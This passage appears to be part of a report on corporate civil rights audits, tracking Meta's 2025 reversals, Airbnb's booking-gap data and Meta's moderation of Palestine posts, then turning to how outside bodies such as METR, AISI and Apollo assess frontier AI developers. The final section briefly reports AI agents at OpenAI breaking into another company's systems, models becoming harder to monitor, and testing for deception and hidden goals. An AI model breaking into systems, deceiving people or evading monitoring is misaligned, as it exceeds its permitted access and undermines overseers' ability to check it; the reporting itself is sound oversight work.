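Meta therefore seems to have dispersed the team rather than dismissed it. It doesn't appear to have named a successor to Austin or described a central civil rights team since, so as of late 2026 outsiders can't tell how many people still do this work or whom they report to.

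Losing the vice president also weakened the audit items that gave that executive a part in policy decisions. Former members of the team can still give advice, but without an executive in that role, they have less standing to insist that the company follow it.

Before 2025, the team had also lost two groups that Meta had named among its close partners in 2021: Responsible Innovation, which looked for ethical problems in products, and Responsible AI. Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation in 2022 while cutting costs (Fortune, 2022). It later split up Responsible AI and moved most of the staff to its generative AI unit, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. A spokesman said the staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. Both decisions came before the 2024 election, so politics was not the only threat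 to the changes the audit had led to.

### Diversity: the clearest reversals

The memo can be compared directly with Meta's 2021 list. A change counts as "reversed" here if Meta withdrew it, and as "weakened" if only part of it appears to remain.

| Item | Change | Status in 2021 | What happened later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hire a civil rights vice president | Implemented | Austin left; no known successor | Weakened |
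| 11 | Expand the vice president's team | Implemented | Staff spread across the company | Weakened |
| 60 | Be more open about diversity strategies | Implemented | Diversity web page went offline | Weakened |
| 61 | Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief operating officer | Implemented | Williams moved to a different role | Reversed |
| 62 | Give the diversity team strong resources | Implemented | Meta ended the team | Reversed |
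| 63 | Use diverse slates for open jobs | Implemented | Meta ended the practice | Reversed |
| 64 | Reduce the risk of bias in performance reviews | Implemented | Gale's memo did not mention it | Unknown |
| 65 | Hold department heads to the diversity policies | Implemented | Most of those policies ended | Weakened |
| 67 | Spend $1 billion a year with diverse suppliers | In progress or ongoing | Meta ended the supplier programme | Reversed |
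| 68 | Spend $100 million a year with Black-owned suppliers | In progress or ongoing | Meta ended the supplier programme | Reversed |
| 69 | Have half the workforce come from under-represented groups by the end of 2024 | In progress or ongoing | Meta ended its representation goals | Reversed |
| 70 | Have 30% more people of colour in leadership by mid-2025 | In progress or ongoing | Meta ended its representation goals | Reversed |
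| 77 | Describe all diversity programmes in one place | In progress or ongoing | Diversity web page went offline | Weakened |

HR Dive found the web page inactive in January 2025, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed to HR Dive's sister publication that the supplier programme had ended.

Meta reversed at least seven of the 21 items on diversity. Three of those seven were among the 65 items that it reported as implemented in 2021, so the 56% implementation rate includes measures that no longer exist.

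The two workforce goals are harder to judge than the rest. By 2021 under-represented groups made up 45.6% of Meta's workforce by its broad definition, which included women, veterans and people with disabilities. Meta then had more than three years to reach half before the deadline at the end of 2024. If it dropped the goal only after that deadline, the goal expired rather than being reversed, but the memo came ten days after the deadline and described the goals as already ended.

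The number of Black leaders at Meta in the United States rose by 38.2% in the first year, more than the 30% the company had promised over five years, while the number of Latinx leaders rose by 18.6%. Ending a goal doesn't undo the hiring it encouraged, but it removes a public commitment that people could hold the company to.

The audit may not have caused all of these changes, including some that Meta reversed in 2025. Facebook announced its supplier and grant commitments in June 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and the auditors recorded them in a report published weeks later.

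### Rules on hateful speech: a poor match

The new rules on speech drew the most anger, but only a few of them correspond to anything on the audit list.

EFF, a US digital rights group that has long criticised Meta for removing too much, compared the old and new wording. Meta still banned claims that people are mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, but it made an exception for claims about gender or sexual orientation. It allowed users to argue for excluding people from military, police and teaching jobs on those grounds. It also removed bans on comparing people to objects, filth or faeces because of a protected characteristic.

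Leaked training materials show how Meta wanted moderators to apply the new wording. Meta now allowed posts denying that transgender children exist and posts referring to women as "property", according to The Advocate's *Meta is ending its DEI programs as it eases protections*, which drew on reporting by Platformer and The Intercept.

None of the 117 items asked for the particular bans that Meta removed. The auditors wanted stronger protection against hate in general, so they would probably have objected, but their list of content rules was mostly about other problems:

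| Item | Rule or action | Status in 2021 | What happened later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Treat claims that a race or religion has, created or spreads COVID-19 as hate speech | Implemented | Meta appears to have dropped the wording on having or spreading the virus in January 2025 | Probably reversed |
| 41 | Ban hate groups and posts that praise or support them | Implemented | In 2024 Meta replaced "praise" with "glorification" | Weakened |
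| 45 | Cover attacks on people from a whole continent or region | Implemented | No clear evidence | Unknown |
| 46 | Remove the exception for humour | Implemented | No clear evidence | Unknown |
| 54 | Ban praise and support for white nationalism and separatism | In progress or ongoing | No clear evidence | Unknown |
| 57 | Study attacks on Muslims disguised as criticism of religion | Implemented | Meta finished the study and wrote a rule, whose current status is unclear | Unknown |
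| 90 | Ban calls to exclude groups from voting or holding office | Implemented | The new exceptions that EFF described concern jobs, sports and bathrooms | Unknown |

Item 41 is unusual because Meta loosened the rule after a different outside reviewer, BSR, asked it to reconsider the ban on praise. A reversal isn't always a broken promise, since following one auditor's advice may require a company to undo changes that another recommended.

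The COVID-19 rule had also lost much of its purpose by 2025, so Meta could defend dropping it as a routine post-pandemic update. But people can still use a disease to stir up hatred of a minority after the emergency ends.

Meta also deleted a line saying that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline, as noted in an essay in Tech Policy Press. The deletion arguably goes against item 52, which asked the company to acknowledge publicly that hate was a problem on its platforms. It has little direct effect on what moderators remove, but the policy no longer includes the reason Meta used to give for removing hate speech.

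Meta has probably also given up on two items about collecting data on the targets of hate speech, since it dropped BSR's very similar recommendation in 2025.

### What was not a reversal

Ending fact-checking in the United States was perhaps the best-known change of that week, but it did not reverse a change the auditors had won, because Facebook started the programme in 2016, before the audit began. Murphy and Cacace had objected that politicians were exempt from it. Although they did not want the programme to end, ending it removed that unequal treatment in the United States.

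Meta noted in 2021 that some of its measures for the 2020 election had expired. A census rule is no longer needed once the census ends, so counting its expiry as a reversal would make Meta's record look worse than it was.

Other items were one-time acts that a later change of policy can't undo, though they don't commit Meta to doing the same again. Meta estimated that it helped 4.5 million people register to vote in 2020, above its goal of four million. By late 2021 it had also given out nearly all of a $100 million package of grants and advertising credits for Black-owned businesses, creators and non-profits.

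### Meta's reasons

Gale's memo gave legal reasons for the diversity cuts. It said recent Supreme Court decisions signalled "a shift in how courts will approach DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and that opponents were already challenging the use of diverse slates. The best-known decision came in June 2023, when the court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling applied to higher education, but several large companies changed their diversity programmes afterwards, ABA Journal noted.

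The legal risk was real, but the ruling did not order Meta to end anything. The ruling was also 18 months old when the memo came out, so it doesn't explain why Meta acted in January 2025. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two months earlier and was about to take office. Meta had just promoted Joel Kaplan, a prominent Republican, to replace Nick Clegg as head of global affairs. It had also pledged $1 million to Trump's inauguration and put a Trump ally, Dana White, on its board.

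Zuckerberg called the "recent elections" a catalyst for the changes to moderation (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). Walmart and McDonald's had also cut diversity programmes after the election. Meta probably responded to both the law and the politics, but both gave it reason to make the same changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

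Meta defended the new speech rules mainly on free expression grounds. It said that immigration and gender were often debated in politics, and that people should be able to post what they could say on television or in Congress. It also said it had been removing too many posts by mistake. It planned to rely less on automated systems to flag posts and to assign more staff to appeals.

Some outsiders agreed. In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, Inserra (2025) praised Meta for dropping fact-checking, allowing more speech on important social questions and trying to reduce errors. Inserra is a fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

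The January changes weren't a complete rejection of the audits. Murphy and Cacace had also wanted fairer appeals, and BSR had criticised wrongful removals. A company that makes fewer mistakes and answers more appeals is following part of their advice.

EFF had hoped for this kind of reform and first responded to the announcement with cautious optimism, but it changed its mind after reading the new rules. It objected mainly that Meta had applied the principle selectively. If people should be free to call others mentally ill in a political argument, it's hard to see why that freedom should cover only arguments about gender and sexual orientation. Meta could justify allowing more debate about these subjects by saying that people argue about them most, but that wouldn't justify a special permission to insult the people concerned.

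### The advisers Meta did not ask

For years Meta had convened a group of outside civil rights organisations to advise on how its policies affected marginalised communities. On January 14, twelve of them wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "shocked and disappointed" and that the company had not consulted the group or its members about the new rules (Meta civil rights advisory group, 2025).

The signatories included the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had sued Facebook over discriminatory ads and later helped it develop staff training. The signatories argued that the new rules would reduce free speech, because people who faced more abuse would post less or leave. They accepted that notes written by users could usefully add to moderation, but thought the notes needed to be backed by reliable sources. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, another signatory, later left the advisory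 group.

Meta had consulted far more widely when it was making rules stricter. Before it restricted attacks on religious and other beliefs in 2021, it consulted more than 110 experts and carried out human rights due diligence. It spoke to nearly 100 experts and community members before banning coordinated mass harassment. Such consultation takes months, and critics could fairly say that it favours the organised groups that take part. But Meta had presented it as the proper way to change a rule, then left out its own advisers when it wanted to move quickly.

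*Meta's Retreat From Civil Rights is a Betrayal of Trust and Progress* (Williams, 2025) contains the response of the National Urban League, one of the twelve. The League's president, Marc Morial, called the changes "a disturbing retreat" from Meta's stated values. In May, The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to restore fact-checking and full moderation (*Leadership Conference letter to Meta on Content Moderation*, 2025). Meta doesn't appear to have restored either.

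The Oversight Board took longer to object. It first welcomed Meta's "renewed push for free speech", a response that the essay in Tech Policy Press called an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement". But in April 2025, the board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board also criticized Meta for sharing nothing publicly about any human rights due diligence it had done beforehand.

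The board asked Meta to assess the possible harm from the new rules, which is roughly what the UN Guiding Principles would have had the company do before adopting them. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* noted that the board operates independently, although Meta funds it. The board still criticised the company in public, but it could not make Meta withdraw the rules.

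Kaplan, who announced the changes to moderation, is now leaving too (Allen, *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, October 2026). A new policy chief could revisit the rules, but there is no sign yet that Meta plans to.

### Google, Amazon, Airbnb and Instagram

Google told its staff in February 2025 that it would stop setting hiring targets for under-represented groups. It had set its best-known target, to have more leaders from those groups, in 2020, a year before WilmerHale began the civil rights audit. Dropping the target was clearly a retreat on diversity, but it may not have reversed a change that the audit led to.

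In December 2024, four months after receiving Loretta Lynch's final report, Amazon told employees that it was winding down some diversity programmes and materials it considered outdated. Without a list of the recommendations Amazon accepted, outsiders can't match the programmes it ended to the auditors' advice. Meta's reversals are the easiest to find, partly because it published the most detailed list.

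Airbnb's programme has lasted longest, judging by its public statements. The company was still reporting on its work against discrimination six years after Murphy's audit and doesn't appear to have announced a withdrawal. That is weak evidence, because a programme can lose staff and money without an announcement. But Airbnb's main commitment is to stop hosts from turning guests away because of their race, which is much less open to political attack than hiring goals.

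Instagram no longer offers the end-to-end encrypted messages whose rollout BSR had assessed. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would stop supporting them after May 8, saying very few people had chosen to use them, and suggested WhatsApp instead. Encryption was Meta's own plan, not a result of BSR's favourable review, and Meta did not have to consult BSR again before removing it from Instagram.

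### What the lasting changes share

A change might be more likely to last if it is part of the product's code, involves an outside partner, has legal force or costs little to keep.

| Change | Built into the product | Outside partner | Legal force | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on targeting housing, job and credit ads | Yes | Civil rights groups that had sued | Yes | No sign of reversal |
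| Fairer distribution of housing ads | Yes | US Justice Department | Yes | No sign of reversal |
| Hebrew classifier and better routing of Arabic posts | Yes | None with power over it | No | In place in June 2025, by Meta's account |
| Staff approval of blocked keywords | Partly | None with power over it | No | In place in June 2025, by Meta's account |
| Encrypted messages on Instagram | Yes | None with power over it | No | Withdrawn in 2026 |
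| Civil rights vice president and team | No | Advisory group | No | Weakened in 2025 |
| Diverse slates and diversity team | No | None with power over it | No | Reversed in 2025 |
| Spending with diverse suppliers | No | Suppliers | No | Reversed in 2025 |

Legal force best fits the pattern of which changes lasted. Lawsuits and a government settlement led to both advertising changes. Austin described the system for distributing housing ads as a joint project with the Justice Department, and Meta planned to extend it to job and credit ads. Neither Gale's memo nor the new speech rules changed these systems. But the law can also work against an audit's recommendations, as when Meta cited changes in the law as its reason for ending the diversity programmes.

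Building a change into the product seems to help it last, because removing it takes engineering work. Instagram's encrypted messages show that a company will do that work if it wants to. A company can also keep a feature but use it less. Meta still had its Hebrew classifier in 2025, for example, but had decided to rely less on automated flagging. It hasn't said whether it now uses the classifier less, or by how much.

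Outside partners made a difference only when they had some power, such as the Justice Department's ability to take Meta to court. The civil rights advisers could only write a letter or leave, and they did both.

The cost of a change explains little about whether it lasted. Meta stopped asking managers to interview a wider range of candidates, even though this is cheap for a company of its size, but kept a classifier that needs continual maintenance.

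Political exposure may matter as much as any of these features. By late 2024 prominent investors, executives and the incoming president were attacking corporate diversity programmes, while few people outside the affected communities were campaigning about how Meta routes Arabic posts to moderators. The quieter changes may have lasted because nobody powerful opposed them. If so, they could be reversed just as easily if someone powerful did.

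Eight rows are too few to settle the question, and all of them concern Meta. The company made or announced three of the four reversals and cutbacks in the same week, so they are closer to one decision than to three separate tests. The two changes with legal force both concern advertising, which was also less politically contested than hiring or speech. A better test is whether Meta keeps its advertising systems once it no longer has a legal duty to run them.

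## Did the audits improve results for users?

Airbnb appears to be the only one of these companies that has repeatedly measured the problem its audit examined and published the results. Between 2021 and 2023, the gap in booking success between guests perceived as Black and guests perceived as white narrowed from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, but the figures don't show how much of that came from the audit. Meta has published nothing similar on the wrongful removals that BSR examined, and Human Rights Watch collected more than 1,000 new examples in late 2023.

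### Outputs and outcomes

Meta's implementation rates measure outputs, which are things a company does in response to an audit, such as writing a policy or hiring a team. If the advice was poor or the staff followed it badly, a company could carry out every recommendation without improving outcomes for people, such as how often they face discrimination or wrongful removals.

Most of Airbnb's 2016 promises were outputs. Murphy listed a commitment that every user must accept, a new nondiscrimination policy and a permanent team to fight bias. Fortune (2016) reported that she knew of no other technology company with such a team. The team mattered more than most outputs do because it later built the tool that Airbnb uses to measure outcomes.

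Meta also reports mainly on outputs. Its annual human rights report for 2024 described its main risks and gave "examples of our actions and mitigations" (Meta, 2025). When a non-profit asked about its due diligence in Israel and Palestine, Meta sent BSR's review, its own progress update, a newsroom post and a letter, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta response on heightened human rights due diligence in OPT/Israel*. One exception is Meta's system for distributing housing ads, which an outside reviewer checks under a legal settlement.

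### The experiment before Airbnb's audit

The strongest evidence of discrimination on Airbnb came from outside the company. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) describes a study conducted in July 2015, eleven months before Airbnb announced its audit. The researchers asked about 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington, D.C., whether a listing was free on a particular weekend about eight weeks later.

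The researchers used 20 guest accounts that were identical except for the name. Ten had distinctively African-American names, ten had distinctively white names, and none had a photo. Each host received a message from one randomly chosen account.

Hosts accepted about 50% of guests with white names and 42% of those with African-American names, making the second group 16% less likely to be accepted. Since only the names differed, they almost certainly caused the gap.

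The gap was about the same for cheap and expensive listings, and for hosts who shared their home and hosts who didn't. It dropped sharply among the 29% of hosts who had a recent review from an African-American guest, which suggests that only some hosts were discriminating.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that the names might also have signalled social class, so they couldn't be sure that hosts were reacting only to race. The guest accounts had no reviews, and good reviews might have reassured some hosts. But every guest starts without reviews, so the result applies at least to new guests.

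The researchers had hoped for about 10,000 responses, but Airbnb shut down their accounts. The same could happen to anyone who tries to repeat the experiment.

### How Project Lighthouse works

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to compare how people of different perceived races fare on its platform in the United States. Airbnb says it developed the tool with Color Of Change, whose president at the time said the group had "negotiated" it.

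The tool uses perceived race because hosts discriminate according to what they perceive, which may not match how guests describe themselves. Somebody therefore has to look at guests' names and photos and label them by race, and those labels could do serious harm if they leaked. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain how Airbnb's anti-discrimination team designed the system to keep the labels apart from the accounts:

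1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected. It then blurs the counts until every combination belongs to at least a minimum number of guests, a standard known as k-anonymity. For example, it might record guests with one and two rejections as each having 1.5.
2. It gives each guest a random number and discards the link between that number and the account.
3. It sends the random numbers, first names and photos to an outside partner, in an encrypted file that only the partner can open.
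4. The partner's staff judge each guest's race without using software to do it, and return only the random numbers and their judgements.
5. Airbnb joins the judgements to the blurred counts. If everyone with the same counts has the same perceived race, it changes one label at random. Otherwise, anyone who knew a guest's counts could work out that guest's label.
6. It removes the random numbers and deletes the files it exchanged with the partner. The remaining data deletes itself after 30 days.

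The blurring makes the results a little less accurate. Basu and colleagues simulated tests with 400,000 booking requests in which a new feature cut the gap by one percentage point. On average, the estimated improvement was about 3% too small when at least five guests shared each combination, and about 11% too small when at least 100 did. They thought a minimum of five would work and that larger samples could make up for the lost precision.

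The team acknowledged that a dishonest employee of the partner could probably still identify some guests by matching their photos to public ones. Academics and privacy groups, including EFF, reviewed the paper and suggested improvements.

### What the booking figures show

Airbnb published the first results in December 2022, using a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021. The "booking success rate" is the share of clicks on "Reserve" that lead to a confirmed reservation. It covers both requests that a host has to approve and Instant Book reservations, which don't need approval.

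Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) added figures for 2023. The failure rates and the last row below follow from the published success rates.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failure rate, guests perceived as white | 5.9% | 3.8% |
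| Failure rate, guests perceived as Black | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| How much likelier attempts by Black guests were to fail | 46% | 37% |

The rates for guests perceived as Asian, Latino, or other or unknown rose from between 93.2% and 93.4% to between 95.7% and 95.8%. (Airbnb's 2022 web summary put the Latino rate at 94.4%, but Fortune (2022) and the 2024 update both give 93.4%, so the higher figure is probably a typing error.)

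Airbnb emphasised that the gap in booking success between Black and white guests had nearly halved. That is true in percentage points, but the relative disadvantage shrank much less. Black guests' booking attempts were 46% more likely to fail than white guests' in 2021 and 37% more likely in 2023. Black guests still benefited, because their failure rate fell from almost nine in 100 attempts to about five.

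Including Instant Book makes the gap look smaller than it would for hosts' decisions alone. If half of all attempts in 2021 used Instant Book and all of those succeeded, the gap among requests that hosts had to approve would be 5.4 points instead of 2.7. Airbnb has said only that most reservations use Instant Book, and guests of different races may use it at different rates, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 5.4.

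Airbnb doesn't appear to have published results for any year after 2023. *2024 update* (2024), its page on discrimination, still presents the 2024 report as the latest. The first two sets of figures came out in December 2022 and December 2024, so a third may be due soon.

### What the booking figures can't show

The eight-point gap in the experiment and Airbnb's 2.7-point gap in 2021 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that discrimination fell. Edelman and colleagues sent enquiries from new accounts to randomly chosen hosts, while Airbnb counted real bookings, many of which needed no host's approval. The experiment also isolated the effect of a name, whereas Airbnb's gap could partly reflect other differences between guests, such as how many reviews they have. Airbnb found that Black and Latino guests tend to have fewer reviews, and that guests without reviews are less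 likely to get a booking.

The figures also don't show why the gap narrowed. Airbnb attributed the improvement to "a number of factors", including letting more guests use Instant Book and making pending requests more prominent so that fewer went unanswered. It made 535 updates to its service over three years and didn't say how much each contributed. The narrower gap is a better outcome for Black guests, but both of the changes Airbnb named could have contributed to it without making any host less prejudiced.

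Since 2018, Airbnb has shown hosts a guest's photo only after they accept the booking. It estimated that this closed less than half a percentage point of the gap between Black and white guests, or about a fifth of it. The effect was probably modest because hosts could still discriminate by name. According to Basu and colleagues, hosts saw a guest's first name when deciding. In the experiment by Edelman and colleagues, hosts discriminated by name even though the accounts had no photos. Edelman and colleagues had suggested that Airbnb conceal names too.

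Airbnb's published figures begin in 2021, five years after the audit. Without a comparable figure for 2016, nobody can tell how much the first round of changes achieved.

The figures also leave out people who gave up. A guest who quit Airbnb after several refusals, or who contacted only hosts who seemed welcoming, doesn't appear as a failed booking. If the guests who faced the most discrimination had left by 2021, the measured gap would understate the problem. Airbnb could learn more by surveying former guests. The booking figures also don't measure how hosts treat guests during a stay, or discrimination against hosts. An earlier study by Edelman and Luca found that Black hosts received lower prices than white hosts for similar listings.

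Airbnb calculates the results itself, and no outsider appears to have verified them. Researchers could run an independent check by repeating the 2015 experiment with the same names in the same cities, if Airbnb agreed not to shut down their accounts.

### Meta and posts about Palestine

The next major test of Meta's moderation after BSR's review was the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 and the Israeli bombardment of Gaza that followed. By then Meta had completed only some of BSR's recommendations.

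The most detailed account of that period is Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). In October the group asked people on Instagram, X and TikTok to send it examples of online censorship related to Israel and Palestine. It published the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew and invited examples from any viewpoint. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 emailed reports, checking screenshots and other evidence. They excluded cases they couldn't substantiate and screened the posts for incitement to violence, discrimination or hostility.

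That left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in which Facebook or Instagram had removed or restricted peaceful posts. All but one involved support for Palestine. In over 300 cases, users showed that they had been unable to appeal. Some mistakes were obvious. Three users reported that Instagram had removed an image of a dead man holding a dead girl, both fully clothed, under its rules on nudity and sexual activity.

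Several of the problems matched subjects on which Meta had already made promises:

| Subject | Meta's position by late 2023 | What Human Rights Watch reported |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of banned groups | Had finished adding an exception for social and political discussion | Hundreds of cases in which Meta restricted neutral mentions of Hamas |
| Ban on praising such groups, and penalties for it | Planned changes for the first half of 2024 | Meta was still removing peaceful posts under the old rule |
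| Telling users about restrictions | Had promised more openness in 2021 | Users lost features without warning |
| Requests from governments | Had promised more openness in 2021 | No meaningful progress |

The first row is the most troubling for Meta because the company had already finished making that change. In one case, Instagram removed a reposted news item in which Gaza's health ministry said that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. The new exception was supposed to protect posts like that. An auditor who only checked whether Meta had rewritten the rule would have marked the change as done.

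The cases are a weaker test of Meta's other changes. Most of the posts were in English, while some of BSR's most important recommendations were about Arabic and Hebrew. Meta's new system for routing Arabic posts to moderators also came a year after the group collected its evidence.

Meta admitted making errors but denied that it systematically suppressed Palestinian voices. It also said that treating about 1,000 examples as proof of systemic censorship was misleading (Luscombe, 2023, *Meta allegedly censors pro-Palestine voices on a global scale, HRW's report claims*).

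Meta was right that the examples don't show how often it made mistakes. They came from volunteers, and nobody counted the posts that Meta left up or removed correctly. People who support Palestine may also have been more likely to see the request or to trust Human Rights Watch with their evidence. The split of 1,049 to one therefore doesn't measure how much more often Meta wrongly removed posts on one side than the other. Human Rights Watch also cautioned that its cases didn't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

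But Human Rights Watch based its charge of "systemic" censorship partly on the causes of the mistakes. It identified six kinds of restriction that each occurred at least 100 times, and traced them to Meta's rules, inconsistent enforcement, reliance on automation and apparent deference to governments. Meta can't refute that by pointing to the other posts it handled correctly. The evidence shows that serious, recurring errors continued after BSR's review, but not whether they had become more or less common.

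Even a full count of wrongful removals in 2023 would have been hard to compare with one from 2021. The violence in 2023 was far worse, and people posted much more about it. Meta had also temporarily lowered the threshold at which its systems acted against posts that might break its rules. So wrongful removals could have risen even if BSR's advice had helped.

Meta could settle much of this by checking a random sample of removed posts in each language every year and publishing the error rates. Meta says it already checks its Arabic enforcement, so it should have some of the data. Human Rights Watch noted that Meta doesn't publish the error rates of its automated moderation.

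### Why an audit's effect is hard to isolate

Better data would show whether outcomes improved, but not whether an audit was the reason. Airbnb's audit came after the Harvard experiment, a lawsuit and a widely shared hashtag, all of which also pressed the company to change. Facebook's audit overlapped with an advertising boycott, press criticism, staff protests and lawsuits over discriminatory ads.

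Comparing these companies with others that had no audit wouldn't solve the problem, because there are few similar companies, and the ones that agree to an audit may already be more willing to change or under more pressure.

A company can measure the effect of a single change much more reliably. Basu and colleagues describe giving a new feature to a random half of hosts and comparing the racial gap in acceptances between the two halves. Outside pressure affects both halves equally, so any difference beyond chance comes from the feature. But such a test can't show whether the company would have built the feature without an audit. Airbnb created its anti-discrimination team as part of its 2016 commitments, and that team built Project Lighthouse. Color Of Change had also pressed for the project, so the audit and the campaign probably both deserve some credit.

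An audit can easily get too much credit for changes that follow it. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and later announced changes, including an end to its analysis of applicants' faces. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced the changes only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

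Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of AI audits in 341 academic studies published from 2018 to 2022 and in examples of audit work by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They found that only some AI audits led to the accountability their authors wanted, such as a redesigned product, a change in company policy or a ban. For audits that companies published about themselves, the paper lists reforms to practices and commitments to future changes, which are mostly outputs rather than results for users.

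The researchers didn't calculate a success rate, and they acknowledged that an audit's impact is often unclear when the audit is published. Some audits that seemed to achieve nothing may have had an effect later. But the researchers also counted impact generously, including media coverage, which doesn't by itself help anyone harmed by an AI system.

Birhane and colleagues found that journalists' investigations had the most impact of the kinds of audit they examined. They also found that audits tended to achieve more when they named a specific target and made specific demands. Whether the auditor had a contract with the company mattered less than the audit's goals, its scope and how the auditors communicated the results. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the journalism examples came from two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, so journalists' audits may typically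 have less impact than these did.

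## How do outsiders assess frontier AI developers today?

Outsiders assess frontier AI developers by invitation, and the developer can often remove confidential details from the assessors' report. Unlike the rights auditors, some of the leading assessors take no fee. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) refuses payment from the companies it assesses, and the UK and US governments fund and run their own testing bodies.

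In 2026 METR criticised part of a risk report by Anthropic, which makes Claude. It also investigated how AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had broken into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) In December the UK's institute reported that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Nobody appears to publish a running count of assessors' recommendations and what developers do about them.

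### From invitation to publication

Either the developer or the outside assessor can suggest an assessment. On July 28, 2026, METR publicly described how outsiders could investigate an AI incident. A day later it agreed with OpenAI to investigate one, though the two had probably been talking already. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is an open offer to developers to study their internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

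The two sides then agree on terms. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell exactly how the assessors ran it, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. The paper has three authors from METR and two from Apollo Research, both of which assess developers, so some of this criticism comes from assessors themselves.

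Confidentiality can cover the existence of an assessment as well as its contents. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased models by codename. This protects commercial secrets, but it could also let an assessment begin and end without the public hearing of it, as Google's civil rights audit nearly did.

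Assessors' access ranges from using a model remotely to working in the developer's offices. They may also get the model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Assessors also have questions that only the company can answer. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR had to take OpenAI's word for the answers.

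The developer checks the text of an assessment before publication. For a study of four companies in early 2026, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

That is a better arrangement than letting the company write the summary, as Amazon and Meta sometimes did. But a company can still make a finding less convincing by removing evidence, even without changing the finding's wording. METR addresses this in some reports by telling readers whether the redactions affected anything important to its conclusions. A similar statement from Foley Hoag would have helped readers of Meta's four-page summary on India.

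### Who pays the assessors, and what they depend on

METR's funding comes from individual and foundation donations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to keep operating.

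METR does accept free access to models and free "tokens", the units in which companies charge for using them. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for assessments, so a developer that cut METR off would disrupt more than a single project. METR could still test any model sold to the public. It relies less on the companies it assesses for money than Murphy or WilmerHale did, but just as much for access.

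METR relies on developers' cooperation for most of its evaluations. It produced 12 of the 15 reports on its list in partnership with them. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR needed no permission to test those models, but it had no inside information about how the companies had trained or used them.

The UK government set up AISI in 2023, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It reports to developers and publishes research on what it finds. It has no client to please, but ministers may want good relations with the companies it tests.

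AISI also gives technical advice but, like the rights auditors, has no power to enforce it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hopes to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started as part of a federal standards agency. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. An AISI post refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is apparently the centre's new name.

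Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the technical document accompanying Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model, even within the company. Anthropic released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. Rights auditors might want their own recommendations to be handled this way, because the company had to deal with Apollo's advice before launch and told the public about it.

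These assessors aren't fully independent of one another. AISI funds METR and partners with it, and people from METR and Apollo helped write the paper by Brundage and colleagues. In such a small field, two assessors who agree may share methods and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### METR's year inside the companies

METR did several different kinds of work with developers in 2026, listed mostly in METR's *Updates*:

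| Published | Subject | Company | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Review of the company's report |
| March 26 | Systems for monitoring internal agents | Anthropic | METR's own test |
| May 8 | Risk from AI automating research | Anthropic | Review of the company's report |
| May 19 | Risk from agents used inside companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR's own assessment |
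| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR's own test before release |
| August 26 | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Investigation of an incident |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | METR's own test before release |
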